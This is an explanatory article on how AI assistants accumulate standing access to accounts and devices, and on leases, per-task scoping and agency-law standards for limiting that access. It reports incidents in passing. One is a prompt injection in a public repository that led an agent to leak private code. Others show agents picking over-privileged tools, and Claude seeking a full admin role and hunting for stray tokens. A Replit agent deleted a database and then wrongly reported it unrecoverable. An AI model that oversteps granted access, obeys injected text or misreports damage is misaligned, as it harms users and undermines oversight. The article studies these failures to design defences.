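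Both companies had reason to stress the other's part. Context.ai pointed to Vercel's settings and noted that Vercel was not its customer, while Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai. Their accounts of how the attacker got in are compatible, and neither involves an AI assistant misbehaving. Anyone with a copy of a token can generally use it, so the access the employee had granted was dangerous even if they had stopped using the product. Approval prompts could not have helped, because the attacker did not need to go through the assistant.

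The first step of the inventory would have revealed this grant. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app and urged Google account owners and administrators to make the same check for it. Vercel estimated that the compromise might have affected hundreds of the app's users across many organisations.

### Rules that people save to stop the questions

Access also grows after the user first grants it, as they tire of permission prompts. Claude Code asks before it runs many shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Users can answer "don't ask again" or write a standing rule in a settings file. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands themselves. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive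 sessions start in that mode.

Many of these rules are broader than they look. Anthropic's figures are 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow any use of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that lets Claude run any Python code lets it do almost anything the user could. A user may write such a rule for one script, but the rule stays in place after the script has finished.

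Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of users with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave blanket permission; in the second, about half did. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

These figures come from programmers using one product, and they predate the August switch to automated review by default. While the automated reviewer is on, it ignores the very broad old rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. An inventory should therefore include rules that currently have no effect.

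Saving a rule is often sensible, since most prompts concern safe commands and people catch few of the dangerous ones anyway, as the earlier test with 1,053 paid testers showed. But a rule saved to avoid an interruption today also removes a check on every later task, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Connections that other agents inherit

An assistant can gain access when someone reuses a credential they made for another purpose. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in collections called repositories. The user gives it an existing token of an older type that grants broad access. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

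Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented the attack. But later tasks may require write access to repair a failing program, or access to another repository. People choose the broad token because the narrow one keeps blocking such tasks.

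Some products offer shared access as a feature. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) announces AI agents that a whole team uses, each with its own files, credentials and connections to applications such as Salesforce. Each person can connect an application separately, or one person can connect it for the whole team. Conversations with the bot stay private, but everyone on the team can use a team-wide connection. A year later, the person who set it up may not know who is using it or for what, and so could not fill in the purpose column alone.

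Heaton retells an account by Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, who created a personal "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his bank accounts. Mac gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month in a channel called "Exec-team" on his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mac learned about shared connections when the head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's bank balance.

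Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, identifies the product as Grok Bot and attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, quotes Mac's description: "an AI agent posted my personal bank balances into our company Slack".

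The read-only permission worked, since no money moved, but it did not limit where the agent could send what it read. Mac's instruction to report only to him did not technically prevent the agent from posting elsewhere. An inventory arranged by agent might well have listed the finance agent's access as "bank accounts, read only", which would have looked safe. Step 5 would have added the work Slack to that entry.

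Mac found out quickly because a colleague saw the mistake and said something. He then disconnected everything: Google, calendars, banking and payments.

### Spare access that an agent may use

Most people never have such a scare, so they have no reason to withdraw access that works. Withdrawing it takes a few minutes and may break something, while leaving it in place has no drawback the user can see. Parkinson and colleagues cite two older measurements of excess permissions among professionals. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, the users and programs with accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

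The number of grants a user accumulates depends heavily on the share they withdraw. Suppose a user makes four new grants a year and withdraws a fixed share of the old ones. The total rises until yearly withdrawals equal new grants. If the user withdraws 10% a year, the total levels off at 40, because 10% of 40 is four. Withdrawing 50% instead would lower that level to eight, while making only two new grants a year and still withdrawing 10% would lower it only to 20. A user who withdraws nothing accumulates grants without limit, even if each one was reasonable when it was made.

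Access that a user's AI agent doesn't need can still do harm, because the agent chooses its tools while it works and may choose a spare one. An ordinary app usually does only what its developers programmed it to do, so its spare permissions can sit idle for years, though a thief could still use them, as one did at Vercel.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how often this happens. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any one of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent checking a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the narrower tools were sufficient. The researchers made calls to the narrower tools fail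 temporarily, with faults unrelated to privileges, such as connection errors. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while a narrower one was still untried.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for a small model called Qwen3-8B. Three models stayed below 10%: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. This spread suggests that the rate depends heavily on which assistant a person uses, though newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

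GPT-5.2 chose higher-privilege tools more often after narrower ones failed. It did so immediately in only 5 scenarios, in 13 more after one narrower tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had. A person whose calendar tool had failed twice might also try something else, but a third narrow tool was available each time. On a real account, the agent could use the broader tool only if someone had already granted it access.

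Telling the agent which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege level to its description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a higher-privilege tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best-performing configuration, that combination raised the share of scenarios completed without a higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

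An agent can also add to the inventory itself. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automated reviewer blocked it. Without the block, Claude would have created a very broad new grant that no person had chosen.

This behaviour also makes the "last use" column a less reliable guide to what Ruth can remove. If her assistant looks up appointments by searching the whole mailbox when a calendar tool would do, the record will show that it used the mailbox this morning, even though the task didn't need it. She has to compare each use with the purpose she wrote down and ask whether a narrower grant would have been enough.

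## Granting access that ends when it is no longer needed

Ruth could withdraw the laptop grant this afternoon, since the one job it was for has finished, but new grants would still accumulate. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023) surveyed 309 phone users in the UK and found that 57.9% had never removed a permission after granting it. They saw no reason to, did not know how, or had never thought about it. For people like these, the grant itself has to specify when access ends.

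A designer can limit a grant in four ways. One is to make it a lease, which ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

| Method | What it prevents | What it breaks | Attention it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope at the start | Operations the user never agreed to | Later tasks that need more | One careful decision, then another whenever a task needs more |
| Permissions worked out per task | Use of access that the current task does not need | Tasks for which the system grants too little | A question each time that happens |
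| Lease | Access that outlives the user's memory of it | Recurring jobs, if nobody renews | One decision per renewal |
| Withdrawal after disuse | Idle access staying open | Jobs that run once a year | Almost none |

Google tells developers to request only the permissions they need. Ruth wanted sorted mail and draft replies, so her assistant needed permission to read, label and draft. If it had only those permissions, an attacker who took control of it could not use it to forward her tax return, even if she never checked the mailbox again. But narrow permissions can still last indefinitely, and they prevent the assistant from doing any task that requires broader access.

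The best-known rule for withdrawing unused access came with Android 11, which Google released in 2020. If nobody uses an app for a few months, the phone withdraws the sensitive permissions the user gave it, such as location, camera and contacts, and notifies the user. The app has to ask for them again when someone next needs it. This takes the user almost no effort, and the user can exempt an app that needs to keep its access. The rule suits phone apps because most of them do little until a person opens them.

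### Working out permissions for each task

Companies often give an AI agent every permission that its role might require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that reads each task description and chooses the permissions before the agent starts. Setting permissions for each task was never practical for human employees, but an agent's tasks arrive as text that a program can read.

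The test used an invented company with six departments, 600 written tasks and fifteen permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each task was labelled with the minimum permissions it needed. Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31 points. A fixed limit for each department applied first. Then a classifier, a fairly small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, chose permissions for the remaining 100.

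The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points that granting everything would have included. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The average task then kept 4.85 points, of which about half a point was unnecessary.

However, the combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. The 84.4% includes these mistaken removals, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable classifier should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. At the same thresholds, the trained classifier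 withheld a necessary permission in 21% and granted an unnecessary one in 23%.

A third layer of fixed rules removed risky pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests. It added nothing when the classifier was working. When the classifier was bypassed, the rules cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan therefore suggests applying such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission.

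Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They want the system to check every action against what the person delegated, instead of trusting a broad credential from the start. They also say a main unsolved problem is how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. For example, 38,000 separately permitted reads would copy everything on Ruth's drive.

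No agent carried out the tasks in Noyan's test. The classifier also reads a description that an attacker may be able to influence, and it will grant extra permissions if someone slips extra instructions into that description. Home users would find the errors tiring too. If Ruth gave her assistant ten tasks a day and the 23% rate carried over, she would face about 840 requests for missing permissions a year.

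### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme that draws on all four methods, which they call elastic least privilege. A program called the issuer hands out credentials and keeps the accounts. It is separate from the AI model, so the model cannot change the rules. The scheme has six parts:

- The **baseline** is the small amount of access that the assistant always has, free of charge.
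- The **envelope** is the most it can obtain without the owner changing the policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of operations and combinations that it may never have. The main forbidden combination is close to the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, sensitive data and a channel for sending information out or changing things.
- A **lease** covers each permission above the baseline. In the paper's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight.
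- The **budget** is a store of points that pays for leased permissions by the minute and refills over time.
- **Automatic return** brings the assistant back to its baseline. A permission ends when its lease runs out, when the assistant gives it up early, or when the budget reaches zero.

The weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. A read lease can therefore last 60 minutes, a write lease 20, and an administrative lease less than 7. For a first request, the price is

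cost per minute = (sum of the weights) × 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the assistant would then have. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three, φ is 1 and the price would be infinite, so the issuer refuses.

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to rename and sort her contracts. It needs to read and write one private folder, and the weights for that access add up to 4. The contracts are sensitive, but nothing untrusted is involved yet and a private folder is not a channel to outsiders, so φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. The access therefore uses 6 points a minute, or 60 for ten minutes. If the assistant has already read a stranger's email in the same session, φ is 2/3 and the ten minutes use 120 points. If it then asks for permission to email a file to someone outside, the issuer refuses, however many points are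 left.

The assistant can see these prices, which should encourage it to choose plans that use fewer points. It could read the contracts for six minutes, work out the new names, and only then lease write access for four minutes. Repeated requests carry a surcharge, which under the paper's settings is about 22% for a second request six minutes after the first. Even with the surcharge, the job would cost about 37 points instead of 60, and the assistant would be able to change files for four minutes instead of ten.

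Returning a permission does not reset φ during a session, because the model may still have what it read in its working memory. This stops an assistant from reading the contracts, returning the permission and then emailing their contents to a stranger. It also blocks ordinary work, such as answering a client who emails Ruth to ask for a copy of a contract, because that involves untrusted content, sensitive data and an outgoing message. The owner would have to approve an exception each time, or set up a trusted way to pass cleaned-up data to a separate session.

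Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack on a coding assistant that had a budget of 600 points, refilled at 5 a minute. A hidden instruction made the assistant request private code repositories one after another. It gained access to eight and held each for 11 to 18 minutes before the budget ran out. The ceiling blocked both of its attempts to publish anything. The owner received a single request listing 22 more repositories, which would look odd to someone who had only asked for a summary of reported problems.

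The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to make the scheme's behaviour visible, so it illustrates the scheme but does not test it. Nobody has shown that AI models respond to the prices, or that owners can cope with the requests that reach them. The guarantees also require every route to a resource to pass through the issuer, and the bank password saved in Ruth's laptop browser bypasses it. Even a short lease can be too long, because an assistant can disclose a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

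Another weakness is that the budget limits bursts of access much better than it limits a small permission that is renewed indefinitely. Under the illustrative settings, permission to read one sensitive resource uses 1.5 points a minute, while the budget refills at 5 points a minute. An assistant could renew that lease every hour without running out, since the increase for hourly requests levels off at only about 8%. The rate also does not depend on the resource's size, so if the owner treats Ruth's drive as one resource, the lease covers all 38,000 files.

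### Who has to act for access to continue

Little research on AI agents examines how to end their access. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for revoking it during use or letting it expire. The counts are estimates from a collection the researchers assembled themselves, but the imbalance remained after they ran fifteen extra rounds of searches on topics such as authority and deletion.

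The survey describes a few exceptions. In one design, an agent's authority expires soon after the agent that delegated it shuts down. Another limits the number of operations instead of the time, which could suit a fast assistant better because a program could delete thousands of files during twenty minutes of write access.

People are likely to approve lease renewals without reading them, as they do other prompts, given that paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Ruth approves a renewal without reading it, she is as exposed as she would be with standing access, so a lease cannot replace a narrow scope.

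Even so, a lease ends access if she does nothing. A permission prompt usually appears in the middle of a task she wants finished, so she has a reason to click "Allow". A renewal request for the forgotten laptop would interrupt nothing, and she could ignore it. With a 90-day lease, the assistant's access, which has lasted sixteen months, would have ended in the third. Using 90-day leases for all five grants would produce about 20 requests a year, far fewer than the 840 above.

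Parkinson and colleagues argue that the text of a request to the owner should draw on the issuer's own records, because a hidden instruction may control the assistant's explanation. For the laptop, the request could include the purpose Ruth originally wrote down and the jobs that have run since.

Some leases will end at a bad time. If the savings grant lapses while Ruth is on holiday, the monthly transfer fails. The system should tell her promptly and let her restore the same grant in one step. For a simple job like this, a year-long lease limited to one small transfer a month would be reasonable, since she would rarely miss a renewal and an unnoticed error would cost little.

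### Counting days or counting use

Under renewal by use, access continues while someone uses it and ends when they stop, which seems to avoid the requests altogether. The difficulty is deciding whose use counts. Here is how a 90-day disuse rule would affect Ruth's grants today.

| Resource | If the assistant's activity counts | If only Ruth's own use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Main mailbox | Stays | Stays |
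| Cloud drive | Stays | Stays |
| Second savings account | Stays | Ends |
| Old laptop | Stays | Ends |
| Home hub | Unknown | Stays |

If the assistant's own activity counted as use, none of the first four grants would expire. A forgotten job copies the drive to the laptop every night, which restarts the 90-day clock for both. The rule fails where the assistant is most active without supervision, and Google's six-month limit on unused tokens has the same weakness.

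A rule that counted only Ruth's own use would end the laptop grant, as it should. But it would also end the savings grant, which she set up so that she would not have to open the account, and it would preserve access to the cameras because she uses the door lock. A more precise rule would check each permission separately and count only activity that serves the purpose she recorded for it. The copying job would then no longer keep the drive grant active, and using the lock would no longer preserve access to the cameras. Somebody would still have to judge which activity serves the purpose.

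A calendar lease ignores activity, so the nightly job cannot extend it. The disadvantage is that Ruth is asked to renew every permission, including access to the mailbox she obviously still wants sorted. It therefore makes sense to use both rules, because a disuse rule can close idle permissions without asking her, while a calendar lease ensures that permissions in constant use eventually come up for review.

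Parkinson and colleagues use an assistant's activity to prompt reviews of its permissions. The system proposes adding a permission to the baseline if the assistant leases it in a large enough share of its recent tasks, and removing a baseline permission if it goes unused. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use suggests that the assistant needs a permission but not that it is safe to hold permanently. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a series of reasonable additions can add up to far too much access.

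### What remains after disconnection

Withdrawing a grant stops the assistant from fetching anything new but does not remove what it has already fetched. In August 2026 Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected a personal assistant called Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, it summarised her emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her mail for later searches. The last stored email reportedly dated from before she disconnected.

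The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) makes a more serious claim, that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users had revoked access. That summary is AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database notes that the reporting on Vo's case does not confirm continued access to her account. In the better-supported version, revoking access worked as designed, but the company still had Vo's old mail.

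Ding and colleagues explain that a fact may survive beyond copies of the original messages, which are the simplest case, in summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, notes shared with other agents, and procedures that the assistant has learned. Deleting all of these requires a record of where each came from, which is often lost when a summary merges many sources. Their survey cites a benchmark that tests whether a change or deletion carries through to the entries that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one of its tasks and 1% on another.

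Running jobs can continue as well. If Ruth withdrew only the drive grant, the nightly copying would fail, but the copies already on the laptop would remain and other jobs there could go on reading them. Withdrawal may also take a little while to work everywhere, and requests already under way may still finish. To disconnect the drive properly, she would need to:

1. Stop the scheduled jobs that use the drive or its copies.
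2. Withdraw the grant on the drive company's own page.
3. Delete the copies on the laptop, and ask the assistant's maker to delete its stored files, indexes and notes.
4. Change any passwords or keys that were in the files, because a copied password works without a grant.

If she suspected an intruder, she should do the second step first.

### Google's rule for AI agents

A provider can impose limits that neither the user nor the assistant's maker chose. On 24 November 2026, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced new terms for software that connects to Gmail, Drive and its other Workspace services. From 1 February 2027, such software must use Google's managed interface if it "is or is driven by an AI Agent" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). The interface consists of servers that follow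 the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to find and use tools. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents may also use Google's command-line tool.

Google presents the managed interfaces as simpler for developers and safer for organisations, with built-in user confirmations, activity logs and controls for administrators. They also allow fewer actions. According to Smith, the public Gmail server lets an agent search and read mail, write drafts and apply labels, but not send, reply or forward. The Drive server lets it read and create files but not move, share or trash them. These limits match what Ruth originally wanted for her mailbox.

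Google gives some partners more tools than other developers. Anthropic advertises a connector for Claude that can send and forward email and move Drive files to the trash. An independent developer whose users have granted the same permissions can only create drafts. Google has not explained who qualifies as a partner.

The terms also cover the problem that Vo ran into. Developers may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised, and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google may also set a 30-day limit on keeping search indexes, user profiles and similar material derived from the data. Smith points out that an assistant with a long-term index of someone's mail would have to rebuild it every month or drop it. However, the assistant can keep rebuilding the index for as long as the grant lasts. Google can suspend developers who break the terms, but it cannot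 easily see what they keep on their own servers.

Enforcement of the main rule has gaps too. The terms forbid disguising an agent, but developers start by declaring whether their software is one, so an undeclared agent could presumably carry on as before until Google noticed. Agents that keep using the older interfaces will break the terms but will still work within the lowest usage limits.

Developers and business customers objected quickly. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints that the change could make it harder to build agents that use business data. Fraga (2026), in *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail*, reports criticism of the costs, the restrictions and the security implications. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, calls the rule a "toll gate" because large users will pay per request from 1 April, and notes that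 Google's own assistant, Gemini, already has access. The commercial objection seems fair, since Google is setting the terms for products that compete with its own. But it does not show that the narrower tools are worse for users, and someone who never checks their mailbox may well be safer with an assistant that cannot send email.

None of the terms Smith describes sets an end date for a grant. If Ruth clicks "Allow" under the new rule and forgets about it, the assistant may have fewer tools, but it can keep using them until something else ends its access.

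## How the assistant should act where its user will not look

Narrow scopes and leases limit what an assistant can do with a resource, but any useful grant of access leaves it some freedom. Ruth's assistant could delete hundreds of her 38,000 files tonight, and she might never find out. Anyone who designs or judges the arrangement needs a standard for how the assistant should use that freedom. Lawyers and bankers have long had rules for people who look after property its owner does not watch, and AI developers have recently written some for their models.

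### An agent's duties in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the American law of agency, and courts often rely on it. Under that law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software is not a person, so Ruth's assistant does not owe her an agent's duties, whatever its maker may owe her. Those duties are still a useful model, because most principals cannot see much of what their agents do.

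An agent has actual authority for an action if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has expressed, that the principal wants it done. An assistant with standing access to Ruth's account therefore needs a reasonable belief that she wants the action tonight, and her click on "Allow" sixteen months ago is only evidence of that. The belief must also rest on something she communicated, not just on the assistant's prediction that the action would be good for her.

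Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends, even if no one withdraws it, when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Ruth wanted the laptop for one job, and the end of that job is arguably such a change, though the assistant still has full control of the machine. A principal's death also ends the agent's authority once the agent has notice of it. An assistant that sorts mail for a user who has been silent for months may receive that notice in an email from a relative.

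Agency law also separates the power to act from the right to act. After a company dismisses an agent, the agent can still bind it to an order if the supplier reasonably believes the agent represents the company. The agent has the power to place that order but not the right. Ruth's tokens are similar, because her bank checks whether a token is valid, not whether she still wants the transfer.

Section 8.05 bars agents from using the principal's property or confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. It makes no exception for property the principal has forgotten. The principal can consent, but the agent must first act in good faith and disclose the facts that would affect the principal's decision. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. By that test, Ruth's click on a screen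 that offered "control" of her home hub is poor evidence that she agreed to the use of her cameras.

Section 8.12 adds three duties, which the parties can change by agreement. Agents must not make the principal's property look like their own, must not mix it with anyone else's, and must keep and provide accounts of what they receive and pay out. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook chapter, describes the third as keeping proper records of all the money and property the principal hands over. An assistant would be mixing property if it put two users' mail in one search index. It would also be mixing property if it let a private finance agent share connections with a work account, which is how Shane Mac's bank balance reached his company's Slack.

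People who hold a power of attorney often act for someone who cannot check on them, perhaps because of dementia. Florida and Maine statutes require them to record every receipt, payment and transaction, whether or not the principal asks. Florida also requires them to make an inventory each time they open the principal's safe-deposit box, and Maine requires the care and diligence that agents ordinarily use in similar circumstances.

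Florida also restricts delegation to a third person. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if authorized, and remains responsible for what the subagent does. Many assistants pass parts of a task to other AI agents, so a limit Ruth sets for her assistant should apply to those agents too.

### Dormant accounts at a bank

A bank usually classifies an account as dormant after a set period, often a year or more, without activity by its owner. Banks then commonly restrict which employees can work on the account and require a second employee to approve a withdrawal or a change of address. These controls are tighter than those on active accounts because banks rely partly on customers to report missing money, so a dishonest employee would prefer to steal from an account whose owner does not read the statements.

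An assistant should follow the same principle and do less on its own initiative with the laptop than with the inbox. It is tempting to do more with the laptop, because no one complains about mistakes there.

The bank's controls may never protect Ruth's second savings account. She has not looked at it in nine months, but the assistant makes a transfer every month under her authority, and the bank may well count this as her activity. In that case, only the assistant can detect her absence.

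### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and asks Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. *Claude's Constitution* also asks Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is observing it, to do careful work that nobody will check, and to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do.

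OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revision expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

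The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and quoted several passages that bear on neglected resources:

- GPT should treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. An old laptop that nobody has touched for sixteen months could easily look like a test machine.
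- GPT should not get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.
- GPT may consider what users would want on reflection, but should not treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

Mowshowitz thinks the first rule should cover all effects, since it makes little sense for only side effects to count as real. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its general section on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, where users can explicitly override it. According to Anthropic's model Opus, which he consulted, the move changes little in practice because of what users could already do. The move could matter for someone like Ruth if she once saved an instruction not to bother her about side effects and then forgot it.

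### From standards to a decision

A designer can turn these standards into questions for the assistant to answer before it changes a resource, sends anything out of it or uses it for a new purpose:

1. Does a current instruction from the user cover both this resource and this action? If not, the assistant does not act, and goes to step 4.
2. Can someone undo the action, and would anyone notice in time to do so? If not, the assistant asks first, unless the user ordered this exact action.
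3. Would the user be surprised? If so, the assistant asks. If not, it acts and records what it did.
4. Is the matter worth a question? If the user may well want the action and waiting would cost something, the assistant asks. Otherwise it leaves the resource alone and mentions the matter in its next report.

The first step is hard to automate. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's automated reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let about nine of them (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For example, one user's request to "Clean up the PR"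 (a set of proposed code changes) did not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Because the first step will sometimes fail, the second has to limit the damage. An action is reversible in practice only if

time to notice + time to repair < time until the change becomes permanent

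Suppose Ruth's drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and the assistant deletes 1,000 of them. She opens about 16 files in 30 days. If she picked them at random from the original 38,000, there would be about a 35% chance that she would look for a missing file before the deletion became final. The assistant should therefore treat the deletion as permanent, despite the trash folder. Archiving an email in an inbox that she reads every day is much easier to reverse.

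An assistant may be wrong about what it can undo. *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a blog post from Zitadel, which sells identity software, describes a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit erased records of more than a thousand contacts from a live database. The agent then wrongly told the team that nobody could recover them. In another of the post's examples, an agent deleted every user account in a team's system, including the administrator's, so nobody could log in to repair the damage. An assistant should be especially careful with actions that remove backups, recovery settings or the access of the only person who can restore things.

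The third step can only stop an action. The assistant's confidence that Ruth would be pleased does not make up for a missing instruction in step 1, because OpenAI tells GPT not to treat that kind of prediction as a decision.

The assistant cannot treat silence as the missing instruction either. Silence can mean agreement when a person knows about a plan, understands it and can easily object. But Ruth has not opened the savings account in the nine months since she granted access, so if she hasn't objected to something there, that is no evidence of what she wants. The assistant should therefore treat an unanswered question as a "no".

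An assistant may be able to reach something without having permission to use it. Zitadel notes that identity systems are good at checking whether a credential can perform an action, but much worse at checking whether someone delegated that action for the purpose at hand. Until those systems improve, the assistant has to make the second check itself.

### Five cases from Ruth's accounts

In the table, "covered" means that one of Ruth's current instructions extends to the action.

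| Possible action | Covered? | Could Ruth undo it in time? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old files to free space | No | Probably not | Ask once, with a list |
| Use a token found on the laptop | No | Not if it exposes data | Leave it alone and report it |
| Run an unrelated job on the idle laptop | No | Mostly, if she knew of it | Leave the laptop alone and report its state |
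| Move idle savings to a better rate | No | Perhaps, at a cost | Ask, then wait |
| Lock out a stranger who has logged in | Only if she agreed in advance | Depends on the step | Warn her at once and stop its own risky work |

The drive is almost full, and new contracts will soon fail to save. Ruth asked for one tidy folder of contracts, and that request does not cover deleting old holiday videos. Even if she had asked the assistant to "free up some space", it would not know which files she can spare. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a program. Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones.

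Ruth's assistant should send her one message that lists the largest files, when she last opened them and what extra storage would cost. It can act alone on smaller matters. If the contracts folder holds two identical copies of a contract, the assistant can move one to the trash, because it was told to keep the folder tidy and no content would be lost.

Suppose the assistant is sorting contracts on Ruth's drive when the drive rejects its usual token. On the laptop it finds another, left by a backup program that Ruth tried years ago, which may still open the drive. The assistant should not use this token or even test whether it works. Ruth's instruction covers the drive and the sorting, but the failure may not be merely technical. She may have withdrawn access or let a lease expire, and using the second token would then override her decision. The assistant should tell her that the connection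 failed and that there is a possibly valid token on the laptop. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude, after a login error, searched through settings files for other tokens instead of asking. The automated reviewer blocks such searches because a token found this way may belong to a different task.

How serious it would be for the assistant to run a new job on the idle laptop depends largely on who the job is for. If the assistant processed another customer's videos or did work for its own maker, it would be using Ruth's property for someone else, which section 8.05 forbids human agents to do. A job for Ruth, such as converting her old photos, would be less serious, and she could stop it later. But she wanted the laptop for one job that is now finished, and a new one would add to the forty scheduled jobs, most of which she does not recognise. The assistant can convert the photos elsewhere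 if she asks. It should tell her that the laptop is still running and list the jobs, but it should not remove any unasked, because even the nightly copy of the drive, which looks like a leftover, might be her only backup.

The savings account earns almost nothing. Suppose it holds $12,000 and another bank pays three percentage points more. The daily limit of $500 would let the assistant move everything in 24 days without breaking any technical rule, but Ruth asked for one small transfer a month. She might be keeping the money there for a reason, and the new account might charge for early withdrawal. Each month of delay costs her about $30, which is little enough that the assistant can ask her and wait for an answer. It should tell her about the charges and any commission that its maker would earn from the new bank. It should not give her until Friday to object, because that would treat her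 silence as consent.

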